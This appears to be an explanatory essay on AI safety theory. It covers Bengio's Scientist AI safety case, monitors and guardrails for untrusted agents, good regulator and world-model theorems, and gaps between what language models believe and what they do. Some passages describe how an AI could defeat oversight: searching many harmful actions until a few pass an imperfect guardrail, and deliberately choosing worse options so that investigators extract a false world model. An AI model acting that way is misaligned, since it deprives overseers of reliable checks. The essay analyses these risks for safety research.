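Even if the posterior is harmless, a trained network will only approximate it, and its remaining errors might by chance serve a harmful plan. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) argues that this is very unlikely, using the game of Go as an illustration. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes 100 moves, a player who moves at random has a 10^−200 chance of getting them all right. Expressed in bits, that is about 664, which resembles a measure of optimisation power. But being rare under random play does not make an outcome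 unlikely after training, since developers routinely train programs that win at Go. Those programs learn to win because their training rewards winning, whereas the Scientist AI's training would contain no reward for influencing the world.

The 2026 theorem makes the same argument with two quantities. It sorts predictors into narrow bands by their loss, which here means how far their answers are from the posterior's. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than the overall limit. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, among networks with random starting weights. C_bad is the most by which training can multiply the share in any band. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

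probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If R_shell is 2^−60 and C_bad is 2^20, then at most 2^−40 of the predictors that training produces in any band are dangerous, or about one in 1.1 trillion. Because this limit holds in every band, it also holds overall, however training distributes the predictors among the bands. If C_bad were 2^50, the limit would be about one in 1,000. If it were 2^60, the limit would be 1, so every predictor could be dangerous.

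LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the paper as a formal safety case. Much of that case consists of premises that nobody has proved:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given a finite C_bad and no predictors that were impossible at the start |
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved within the paper's model |
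| R_shell is tiny | Argued from the coordination that serious harm requires |
| C_bad is not too large | Argued from the lack of any reward for consequences |
| Training brings the predictor close to the posterior | Assumed |
| "x is true" keeps its ordinary meaning | Assumed, with supporting arguments |
| The posterior is safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment | Assumed |

The last assumption also matters for R_shell. If the posterior were dangerous behind the guardrail, predictors very close to it probably would be too, and R_shell could be close to 1.

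The argument that R_shell is tiny concerns harms that require a particular combination of many errors. In the paper's example, a guardrail supervises a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 healthy users requires 100 wrong safety judgements per user. If 1 percent of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 errors is 10^−20,000.

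An appendix replaces the assumption of independence with a geometric argument. It treats a predictor's errors as an arrow with one coordinate for each possible query. The loss determines the arrow's length but not its direction. Suppose there are 10,000 queries, and a dangerous predictor has to concentrate its errors on a particular 100 of them. If all directions are equally likely, those 100 queries account for 1 percent of the squared error on average, and the chance that they account for 10 percent or more is below 10^−313.

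Real errors may be much less random. One network answers every query with the same weights, so a single false belief, such as that flattery never harms anyone, could cause all 10,000 wrong judgements about the chatbot. If 1 percent of the predictors in a band held that belief, R_shell would be at least 1 percent, and a C_bad of only 100 would make the bound useless. According to the appendix, its estimate can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions in which networks commonly vary, but such a false belief should conflict with other things the predictor has learned. That will often be true, but it is a claim about how networks generalise that would need experimental support.

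R_shell is also easy to misunderstand, because the theorem requires dangerous predictors to be rare in every band, including among the extraordinarily few random networks that happen to predict well. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee covers anything a randomly initialised network could do only by incredible luck, and asked what evil could come from such a network. Very little could, because nearly all random networks are incompetent, but that doesn't show that dangerous predictors are rare among the few that predict well.

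The case for a small C_bad is that training favours accuracy and coherence and contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, for example if a goal-seeking process inside the network also helped it predict. Nobody can currently calculate C_bad or R_shell directly, but researchers could train many networks and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though the claim could still be false if they found none.

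### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem doesn't cover people who deliberately use an honest predictor to do harm. It also excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes that result from too little data or computing power, even though a single such mistake could kill someone. The definition of "dangerous" uses the posterior's own probability of harm, so a hazard that the data don't reveal doesn't count as dangerous. The paper also leaves out hostile queries, deliberately corrupted training data and interactions among several predictors.

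The guarantee also doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a software agent proposes installing a patch and the predictor forecasts the consequences. The arrangement also includes independent verification and operational controls, which seem wise because a proof about the predictor alone can't show that the whole arrangement is safe.

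### The demand for agents

The best-known objection to tool AI is that people won't be content with tools. The writer Gwern Branwen made this case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A person has to read a tool's advice and act on it, so a company that lets its AI act directly can work faster and more cheaply than a competitor that doesn't. He also argued that agents will become more intelligent than tools, partly because they can choose what data to gather.

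Bengio and colleagues largely agree about the incentives. They write that competition between companies and between countries favours more autonomous and therefore more dangerous AI. They also admit that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, taking that action and telling it the result.

Bengio replied in 2026 that honest prediction can help even if people insist on agents. Companies could first use the predictor to check the actions of agents they don't trust. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, said that Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos, which is a problem if the company doesn't trust Mythos. A predictor trained differently would be a more independent check.

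The second step would be to build an agent from the predictor. For each possible action, software would use the predictor to estimate the chance of achieving the user's goal and the chance of causing harm. Suppose one action has a 95 percent chance of success and a 2 percent chance of harm, while another has chances of 90 percent and 0.1 percent. If the limit on the chance of harm were 1 percent, the agent would choose the second. Unlike a goal that emerges during training, the agent's goal would be written down, so people could inspect it.

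However, searching hard for good actions can defeat such a limit. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 100,000, a search through a million harmful actions will find about ten that pass. To prevent this, Bengio proposes using one network both to choose actions and to judge harm, and training it not to search areas where its judgements of harm are unreliable. The network would also estimate its own uncertainty so that the system could reject doubtful cases.

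Bengio says that similar mathematics can give such an agent similar guarantees, but the 2026 theorem doesn't cover it. Building the agent answers the objection that nobody will want the Scientist AI. However, the agent would have goals and affordances again, so the simplest argument for safety, that the system lacks two of the three pillars, would no longer apply. The agent's safety would depend on how well the predictor judged harm and on whether the written goal was good.

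### Whether it will arrive in time

Even a sound design could come too late to matter. In the interview, Bengio said LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and expected to have hundreds of millions soon, mainly from governments. He called even that "peanuts" compared with what the leading companies have. The mathematical guarantees require training a predictor from scratch, and a full agent would need about as much computing power as the best existing models. Using an equally capable predictor as a monitor would roughly double a company's computing costs.

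Bengio expects to save time by reusing existing network designs, hardware and raw text, since only the training objective and the presentation of the data would change. LawZero plans to start with small models and further training of existing ones. These early versions might reduce deception and work as guardrails, which could allow more time to develop the full design. They wouldn't have the full design's guarantees, so their use would have to be justified by test results, as with any other monitor.

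Wiblin raised a different worry about priorities, arguing that if simple fixes to current systems could cut the risk of disaster from 50 percent to 10, they would be worth four times as much as a perfect method that removed the last 10 points. Bengio answered that researchers should pursue both, and that he finds even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying unacceptable. His answer is a good reason to fund the research, particularly as it costs little compared with what companies already spend, but not a reason for those companies to wait for the results.

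## Whether control requires prediction

LawZero wants to build a system that predicts without controlling. Systems of the opposite kind, which control without predicting, have existed for centuries, and engineers understand them well. They are a problem for anyone who hopes to use prediction scores as an early warning of dangerous AI, because the scores would not detect a system that could gain influence without predicting well.

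### Control by feedback

Many early steam engines had a centrifugal governor, which consists of two weights on hinged arms that spin with the engine. When the engine speeds up, the weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, they drop and open the valve again. Suppose a heavier load would slow the engine by 20 revolutions per minute (rpm) if the valve didn't move, and the governor adds back 9 rpm for each rpm the engine is below its original speed. The engine then settles only 2 rpm below that speed, where the governor adds back 18 of the 20 rpm. The governor does this without measuring or predicting the load.

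Perceptual control theory, which the American engineer William Powers developed in the 1960s and 1970s, explains much of human and animal behaviour in the same way. According to the theory, people act to keep what they perceive close to what they want to perceive. A driver stays in the middle of the lane by steering against any drift, whether from wind, a sloping road or a soft tyre. The driver doesn't know how far the wheel will need to turn ten seconds from now, but knows roughly where in the lane the car will be.

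Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, applied a similar idea to mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. Independent layers linked the robots' perception directly to action, with no central program building up a picture of the office. One layer might turn a robot away from nearby objects while another made it wander. Brooks held that the world is its own best model, so a robot that can look at a chair whenever it needs to doesn't have to remember where the chair is. In the passages quoted in a later historical review, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, he disputes the assumption that a machine needs an objective model with a separate entry for every object it tracks. Critics often took him to be making a broader claim that rejected representation altogether.

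Feedback of this kind works best when errors do little harm and the response is quick. If a shower takes half a minute to respond to the tap, someone who reacts only to the current temperature will turn the tap too far one way and then too far the other. A wrongly wired controller also makes things worse, like the thermostat wired to an air conditioner. The designer therefore had to predict which way the heater would change the temperature, as defenders of models can point out, but a test of the thermostat itself would still show no ability to forecast.

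### What the good regulator theorem proves

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked what a controller must have to succeed. His law of requisite variety sets the minimum number of different responses it needs. Suppose a machine can develop eight different faults and, under any one setting of its controls, each fault leads to a different result. An operator with two settings can at best reduce the eight possible results to four. To get the same result every time, the operator needs at least eight settings.

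The operator also has to match the setting to the fault, which seems to require some knowledge of the machine. Conant and Ashby set out to prove that such knowledge is necessary in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). Accounts by their followers, such as Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models*, present the result as a stronger version of requisite variety, in which a regulator needs a representation of the system as well as enough responses.

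In the theorem, the state of the system and the regulator's response together determine an outcome. The best regulator gives the outcome the lowest entropy, making it as predictable as possible. Suppose a room ends up comfortable 70 percent of the time and stuffy 30 percent, which is an entropy of 0.88 bits. If the regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes the other in the same weather, it could always produce "comfortable" in that weather instead. That might raise the 70 percent to 80, and the entropy would fall to 0.72 bits. The best regulator therefore never produces different outcomes in the same state. It might still choose at random between two responses that lead to the same outcome, but this is needless complexity. Without that randomness, the regulator's response depends only on the state of the system.

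Conant and Ashby call any such rule a model, a much weaker sense of the word than usual. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the rule could prescribe the same response in every state. If a closed window keeps a room at the same temperature whatever the weather, "leave it closed" is an optimal rule and counts as a model of the weather. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the state perfectly. Because low entropy is the only standard of success, a heater that held a bedroom at exactly 45 °C would be a perfect regulator. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to outcomes that are partly random.

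Conant and Ashby discuss control by reacting to errors, which is how a thermostat works. They call it "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method", because an error has to occur before anything corrects it. In their example, when a cow's blood cools, its brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat. If someone blows icy air past the cow, nerves in the skin react first, and the blood gets warmer without cooling beforehand. The example is a good reason to expect the best regulators to sense causes early. But the theorem doesn't apply to regulators that only have to be good enough, such as thermostats.

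In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) repairs the result by changing the task. The regulator first receives some data about the system and stores a summary. Later, before it acts, it receives a second piece of information that determines what it has to do. For example, suppose a gambler studies the weather in the morning and may keep only a short note. In the evening, someone offers a ticket that pays $1 if it rains the next day. If the price is always 50 cents, the note only has to record whether the chance of rain is above one half. But if the price could be anything, the note has to distinguish a chance of 0.6 from one of 0.9, because a ticket at 75 cents is worth buying at 0.9 but not at 0.6.

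Wentworth shows that the summary must contain the regulator's full probabilities for the state of the system, and nothing else, if four conditions hold. The regulator must choose optimally, it must store no more information than it needs, the information must arrive in stages, and the later tasks must vary enough that any two different sets of probabilities would sometimes call for different choices. Most people would call such a summary a model, but it need not be a world model. The gambler's note, for example, describes tomorrow's weather and contains nothing about the effects of the gambler's actions.

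In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) accept that researchers have built many simple artificial creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model. They show that an observer can still interpret any agent that can perform a regulation task as having a model. The result is very broad, but if it applies to thermostats, we can't use it to distinguish them from planners.

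### How much a measurement can add

Even a thermostat has to measure something. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a limit on how much a controller gains from each measurement:

entropy removed with measurement ≤ most entropy removable without it + I(X; C).

X is the state of the system, C is what the controller has learned about it, and I is their mutual information. Each bit the controller learns can therefore reduce uncertainty about the system's final state by at most one extra bit.

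Suppose a lamp in another room is equally likely to be on or off, and a button switches it between the two. Someone who wants it off but can't see it gains nothing by pressing the button, so the uncertainty stays at 1 bit. A sensor that is right 90 percent of the time provides 0.53 bits of information about the lamp. Pressing the button only when the sensor reads "on" leaves the lamp off 90 percent of the time. This reduces the uncertainty by 0.53 bits, to 0.47, which is the largest reduction the sensor's information allows.

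If the button instead always turned the lamp off, it would remove the whole bit without any measurement. This is why the limit includes a separate term for control without measurement. In their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd explain that this term must be the best result across all possible starting probabilities, because taking a measurement changes the probabilities a controller faces.

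Under the limit, a controller cannot precisely control an uncertain system unless it has information about the system's present state or can act forcefully enough. That information need not include a forecast. A governor, for example, satisfies the limit by responding to the engine's speed, without predicting anything.

### Extracting a world model from a policy

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask what a system must know if it can achieve many different goals. Their agent's policy takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer and report the fault, so it must judge which is more likely to work.

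The theorem covers imperfect agents. An agent with a failure rate of δ achieves each goal up to a given depth at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent achieves a goal 80 percent of the time, this agent achieves it at least 72 percent of the time. The theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and rules that never change, and that the agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The agent must have at least two actions and may not choose at random.

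Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can give goals to such an agent can work out how its environment behaves, without looking inside the agent. Suppose a push opens a stiff door with probability 0.7, and an investigator wants to learn this number from a robot. The investigator gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways: turn left at the start and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or turn right at the start and then have it open more than k times. The robot returns to the door after each push and has no time limit.

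The robot's first turn shows which alternative is more likely to succeed. When k is 6, the chance of at most six openings is 35 percent, so a perfect robot turns right. When k is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62 percent, so it turns left. The investigator asks about each k in turn and, because the switch comes at 7, estimates the probability that the door opens as 7/10. Repeating this for every state, action and result produces a complete world model. The robot never has to try the door, because the investigator needs only its answers about what it would do first.

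An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, because it is allowed to pick the worse alternative when the two are nearly equal. For a true probability p and a maximum goal depth n, the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5 / (10 × 0.9)) = 0.24 at depth 11 and √(0.5 / (100 × 0.9)) = 0.07 at depth 101. Each trial uses two sub-goals and the opening move uses one, so these depths correspond to 5 and 50 trials.

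| Goal depth | Trials | Largest error, failure rate 0.1 | Largest error, failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The limit of 0.71 is uninformative, since an estimate of 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5. But the same column shows that even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate must have an accurate model if it maintains that rate on long enough goals.

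The bound is much less informative about rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.01, at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.015, more than the probability itself. The agent could therefore treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. An AI could be good at long tasks without knowing that its actions have a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing an accident.

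### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the extraction method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. For goals of depth 50, the average error of the extracted probabilities was 0.157 for the least-trained agents and 0.034 for the most-trained. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about failure rates, but the method still worked well on average.

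However, these agents learned an explicit world model and planned with it. The experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model, even from an agent that violates the proof's assumptions. It doesn't show that an agent without an explicit model has a hidden one. Only the proof supports that claim, though the proof doesn't depend on how the agent was built or trained.

A second theorem covers agents that must achieve their goals immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is perfect, we can infer nothing about the transition probabilities from its behaviour, because it only has to choose the best action, which can be the same in very different worlds. If leaving a heater off warms a room with probability 0.2, switching it on is the right choice whether that works with probability 0.9 or 0.3. Longer goals with alternatives force the agent to compare how likely different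 outcomes are, so the values of the probabilities start to matter.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" way to build a general agent, meaning one that avoids learning how the world works. Brooks could reasonably answer that his robots had no separate model, and the theorem doesn't contradict him. It shows that a capable policy contains information about how the world works, but Richens and colleagues note that it doesn't show the agent uses that information to plan. Zhu (2026) similarly holds in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that an agent can learn to act without an explicit model, but that acting effectively often requires capturing the relevant parts of how the environment behaves.

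The theorem also requires the agent to do well on its first attempt. A system that can try thousands of times and keep whatever works needs no model at the start, just as evolution needed none to produce wings. But a system can't rely on trial and error when a failed attempt is fatal or alerts someone who can prevent the next one.

Richens and colleagues suggest that people could use the method to find out what a capable AI knows, even when they can't inspect its internals. This would help supervisors check an AI's plans in areas where it knows more than they do. But the investigator has to assume that the AI is trying to achieve the goals it receives. If the AI deliberately chose the worse alternative, the investigator would get a false model.

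### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The first is that the agent never chooses at random. The proof can still recover a model from an agent that sometimes does, but it now requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would succeed at least half as often as the best agent while knowing nothing about the odds. The guarantee is also weaker, so with a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and 50 trials, the error can be up to 0.12 instead of 0.07.

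The second assumption is that the agent sees which state it is in. Cifuentes proves that the result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no time limit. A blindfolded robot that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it as many times as necessary. Its only real decision is the first one, between "at most seven openings" and "more than seven". It has to know the odds to choose correctly, even though it may never find out that it achieved its goal.

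The theorem depends on stating the goals in terms of what actually happens. If they refer only to what the agent observes, and everything looks the same to it, then the agent can achieve them perfectly and know nothing about its environment. In practice, a developer might reward a cleaning robot for a clean floor or for a camera image of a clean floor. The theorem gives us less reason to expect the robot to know about the floor in the second case. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to hurry.

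In another respect the result is stronger than the original, because Cifuentes needs only goals with two alternatives, while the original method combines a huge number of possible sequences in each question. This makes the theorem more relevant to real systems, which are more likely to be good at simple choices than at goals with millions of acceptable sequences.

### Cases where knowledge and influence come apart

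These theorems concern agents that can achieve many goals. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) proves with three simple constructions that, without that condition, an agent can have either knowledge or influence without any of the other.

In the first case, an agent sees a hidden value perfectly and there is nothing else to know, but none of its actions has any effect. It is like a passenger reading a departure board, who knows when the train will leave but can't change the time. The agent's empowerment (how much its actions could influence what it later observes) is zero.

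The second construction reverses this. If someone is locked in a room with eight light switches and a door that opens with a secret code, the switches allow 256 patterns of light, which is 8 bits of empowerment, but using them reveals nothing about the code. In Csaky's own example, a robot controls a light switch but never learns whether a hidden latch is open. If developers rewarded the robot for empowerment alone, it could score well by switching the light on and off.

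In the third construction, an agent predicts an outcome perfectly because it forces it. A person who wipes a whiteboard knows it will be blank without having read what was on it. Csaky suggests that a language model could do something similar by making users answer in a format so narrow that it can predict their answers without knowing what they want. This takes more direct control than making a forecast that comes true because people believe it.

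Csaky also calculates how much overwriting a value reduces an agent's later accuracy. Suppose a system holds one of 16 equally likely values, and an agent can either inspect the value or replace it with zero. Both options let the agent predict the final value perfectly, so both have a log loss of zero. If someone then asks for the original value, the agent that inspected it is always right, while the agent that replaced it is right one time in 16. Training on the final log loss gives an agent no reason to inspect the value, and it may overwrite the value if that is slightly easier.

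A good prediction score is ambiguous when the system can also act on what it predicts. Csaky recommends varying the hidden state and restricting the system's actions during testing. If the predictions get much worse once it can't interfere, the system was controlling the outcome more than understanding it.

The constructions are deliberately artificial, so they show what is possible but not what is common. Another of Csaky's results is that a controller does need to know the hidden state when no single course of action works in all the possible states. A driver who doesn't know whether a car is in forward or reverse can't safely press the accelerator. The driver can solve this by looking at the gear lever, or by moving it to "drive" without looking.

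### How far control can go without a world model

A system can control its surroundings without a world model when the goal is fixed, the response is quick and someone has already found a rule that works. Such a system can still do harm. A computer worm that copies itself onto every machine it can reach may shut down a hospital without forecasting anything. A low score for prediction is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe, particularly if the system can copy itself or make many attempts.

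The worm has only one method, so it stops spreading once engineers fix the flaw it exploits, and it can't work out what to try next. An agent that could handle whatever its opponents did, over many steps and without practice runs, would be much closer to the agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem. To keep succeeding at varied goals that take many steps, it would have to contain accurate information about the effects of its actions.

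The real world isn't finite or fully visible, and its rules change. Richens and colleagues expect this to make a model of the world harder to learn but no less necessary, so how well an agent can learn the way the world works would limit how well it can generalise. Cifuentes' results support them when an agent's goals concern what really happens, but not when they concern only what the agent observes. With that exception, developers who train an AI to carry out many long tasks should expect it to acquire predictive knowledge, even if they never train it to predict.

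## Whether a good predictor makes a good controller

A system that achieves many long-term goals must contain accurate predictions, but accurate predictions do nothing until somebody connects them to actions. If a few lines of code were enough to connect them, any improvement in log loss could soon improve control. If connecting them takes much more work, a very good predictor could remain a poor agent for years.

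### Doing what a successful actor would do

The simplest way to turn a predictor into a controller is to train a model on records of what people or programs did, ask it what a capable actor would do next, and do that. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts a chess grandmaster's moves, which becomes a chess player when someone plays the moves it predicts.

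Language models suit this method because people wrote most of their training text, so predicting the text includes predicting what the writers would do. Murray Shanahan and colleagues describe such a model as a simulator that can play many characters. At any moment it plays a weighted mixture of the characters who might have produced the text so far. A goal-conditioned model makes the choice of character explicit. In a Decision Transformer, for example, each training record includes the player's score. The user enters a high score, and the model predicts the actions that would go with it.

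Douglas and colleagues describe two reasons why an agent built from a predictive model can perform worse than the best actors in its training data, even if the model predicts that data perfectly. A larger model or more data of the same kind would therefore not help.

### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains one of these reasons with an example of two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

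This model is a perfect predictor. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert has opened one, it predicts a prize with certainty. If the model chooses the box instead, it picks one at random, treats its own choice as if an informed expert had made it, and again predicts a prize with certainty, but half the time it finds a frog. Ortega and colleagues call this an auto-suggestive delusion.

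Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. Opening a box without knowing where the prize is provides no evidence about where the prize is, so the probability of a prize should stay at 1/2:

P(prize | the expert opened box 1) = 1, but P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1/2.

The "do" marks an action that the system chose without the expert's knowledge. Calculating the second probability requires knowing what causes what. If a magician always put the prize into whichever box the player had chosen, the records would look the same, but any choice really would win. More records of experts opening boxes could never show which world the model was in.

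Douglas and colleagues give a more practical example. A stock trader has private information about whether a share will rise or fall, so the trader buys before every rise, sells before every fall and always makes a profit. A model that sees only the trades and the profits learns that both buying and selling lead to profit. If it trades for itself, it buys or sells at random and loses money about half the time, while predicting a profit on every trade. Having the model check its own trades wouldn't help, because it would approve them all.

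Something similar may happen when a language model guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a research paper. Once the name is in the text, the model may treat it as evidence and build on it, because in the training data a name in that position usually came from a writer who had checked. Douglas and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and their experiments used small models and simple games.

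In one of those games, the player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings were always the same and five changed from game to game, but the experts in the training data knew all 15. A model trained on their games was badly wrong about whether its own attempts had opened the lock. After further training on its own attempts, its error on the researchers' measure fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent. The further training corrected the model's overestimate of its success, but couldn't teach it the five remaining settings because they were different in each game.

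The delusion arises only when the person being imitated had information that the model lacks. If a video shows everything a driver reacted to, a model that imitates the driver has no reason to draw false conclusions from its own steering.

### The three-cards game

A predictor can also make a poor agent when nothing about the game is hidden. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a player plays a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds earn a reward of 1. Any sequence that starts with a heart earns 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. A sequence that starts with a diamond and includes a heart earns nothing. The best strategy is to play three diamonds.

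Suppose the training data come from people who play at random. Half of them open with a heart, and half of those win, so these winners are 1/4 of all players. The other half open with a diamond, but only a quarter of those play two more diamonds and win, so these winners are 1/8 of all players. Therefore 3/8 of all players win, and the share of winners who opened with a diamond is 1/8 ÷ 3/8 = 1/3. If we ask a perfect predictor what a winner would play first, it gives the diamond a probability of 1/3 and the heart 2/3.

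An agent that follows these probabilities opens with a diamond in a third of its games. It then always plays two more, because every winner who opened with a diamond did so. It wins all of these games and half of the others, for an average of 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. This is much better than the random players' average of 3/8, but the best strategy averages 1. An agent that picked the opening after which people won most often would average only 1/2, because it would always open with a heart.

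The prediction is correct for the people in the data, since most who open with a diamond go on to waste it, but the agent would not waste it. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch "predictor-policy incoherence". It makes an agent avoid plans that need several good moves in a row, because the people it learned from seldom completed them.

More records of random players would only confirm the figure of 1/3. But suppose the developers let the agent play and retrain the model only on the games it wins. The agent wins every game it opens with a diamond and only half of those it opens with a heart, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond.

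| Player | Chance of opening with a diamond | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Predictor asked what a winner would do | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Feedback from acting thus provides information about how this particular agent plays, which more of the same passive data does not. In the three-cards game, planning can provide the same benefit. The predictor already gives three diamonds a payoff of 1, so a planner like AIXI's, working backwards from the last round, would find the best strategy without playing at all. The stock trader's problem is harder because the records don't show the effect of a trade made by an uninformed trader. To learn that, the model would have to make such trades or learn how markets work from another source.

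Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in any finite game of fixed length in which the player sees the full state and wins or loses at the end. The result requires the original players to give every possible move some chance, but in practice a very small chance may not be enough. If an agent initially opened with a diamond once in a million games, that chance would have to double about 20 times to reach even odds, and a developer who recorded 10,000 games would probably have no diamond opening to train on.

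The researchers also trained a small model on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, then had it play first against a random opponent. A draw counted as half a point. The model averaged 0.57 points when it imitated ordinary play and 0.71 when the researchers asked for winning play. Two rounds of retraining on its own games raised the 0.71 to 0.83, although a perfect player would score nearly 1. The measured incoherence was no lower at the end than at the start, but the theorem guarantees only that it disappears in the limit.

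### Knowing and doing in language models

Companies now train language models extensively on their own outputs, so we can't assume they still have these problems. But researchers still find models that state the right answer and then do something else.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. In each of 64 games, it had 50 chances to press one of several coloured buttons, each of which paid a random amount around its own hidden average. The researchers told it to use a standard rule called UCB, which gives each button a value:

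average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n).

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times that button has been pressed. The second term favours buttons that the player has seldom tried, and a button with no presses has infinite value. The model had to write down the rule, calculate each button's value and press the button with the highest value.

The model correctly calculated which button to press in 87 percent of decisions. In those cases, it pressed that button only about 24 percent of the time, and 64 percent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. In one example, after pressing only blue and green, it wrote that the other buttons had infinite value and that it would explore them later, then pressed green again. In the conference version of the paper, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) add that more forceful instructions, including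 explicit reminders to try new buttons first, made little difference.

This is clear evidence that a written conclusion may not determine the action that comes a few words later. It is less direct evidence about prediction, because it concerns a rule for acting rather than a forecast. Gemma 2 is also an old and fairly small model.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested four newer models on a task that does require forecasting. Each model managed an importer's stock for 26 weeks and had to infer six hidden conditions, such as a failing supplier or a congested port, from noisy weekly reports. The model's orders couldn't change these conditions. A model scored 0 if it did as well as a simple rule that ignored the reports, and 1 if it matched a program that calculated exact probabilities from them.

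The models correctly named 84 to 88 percent of the hidden problems, usually within a week. But their scores ranged from 0.62 down to −0.23, and two of the four did worse than the rule that ignored the reports. In the games with long-lasting problems, every model ran out of stock in at least a third of the weeks when it had correctly identified a problem. The two worst models ran out least often in those weeks, and their records suggest they spent too much on protection. Flying in goods, for example, cost $15 a unit, compared with $4 by sea and $20 for each missed sale.

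Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models' main weakness is failing to take the costly action that a correct belief calls for. Their results support this, but naming a problem is easier than predicting how long it will last. The program that set the upper standard used the true probabilities of each problem starting and ending, while the models had only a verbal description, so some of their shortfall could come from imprecise forecasts.

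*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this uncertainty by using a small maze and showing the model the complete map at every step. The researchers tracked which move OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b preferred as it reasoned, and separately asked it about the state of the maze. Its preference changed from a best move to a worse one 161 times. In 66 of these cases, all six of its answers about the current state stayed correct. In three other examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into the wall anyway.

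They also estimated how much value each move lost, given what the model's internal activity suggested about its position. Reasoning reduced the average loss from 0.47 to 0.27, even though the position became harder to read from that activity. The answers about the maze are better evidence, because the 0.47 figure is shaky. The values behind it predicted only 29 percent of the model's moves in new situations, and guessing at random among four directions would get 25 percent right.

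A model can also fail because it predicts too faithfully. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect at the first step, but by the fifteenth, even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

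If every step had the same independent chance of success, a system with 99 percent accuracy would have an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 percent, it would be about 693 steps, so a small gain in accuracy would greatly increase how long a task the system could finish. But Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because of the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record, the models made more errors afterwards, and larger models were no less susceptible. We would expect this from a good simulator, since whoever produced a record full of errors will probably make more.

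### What the conversion costs

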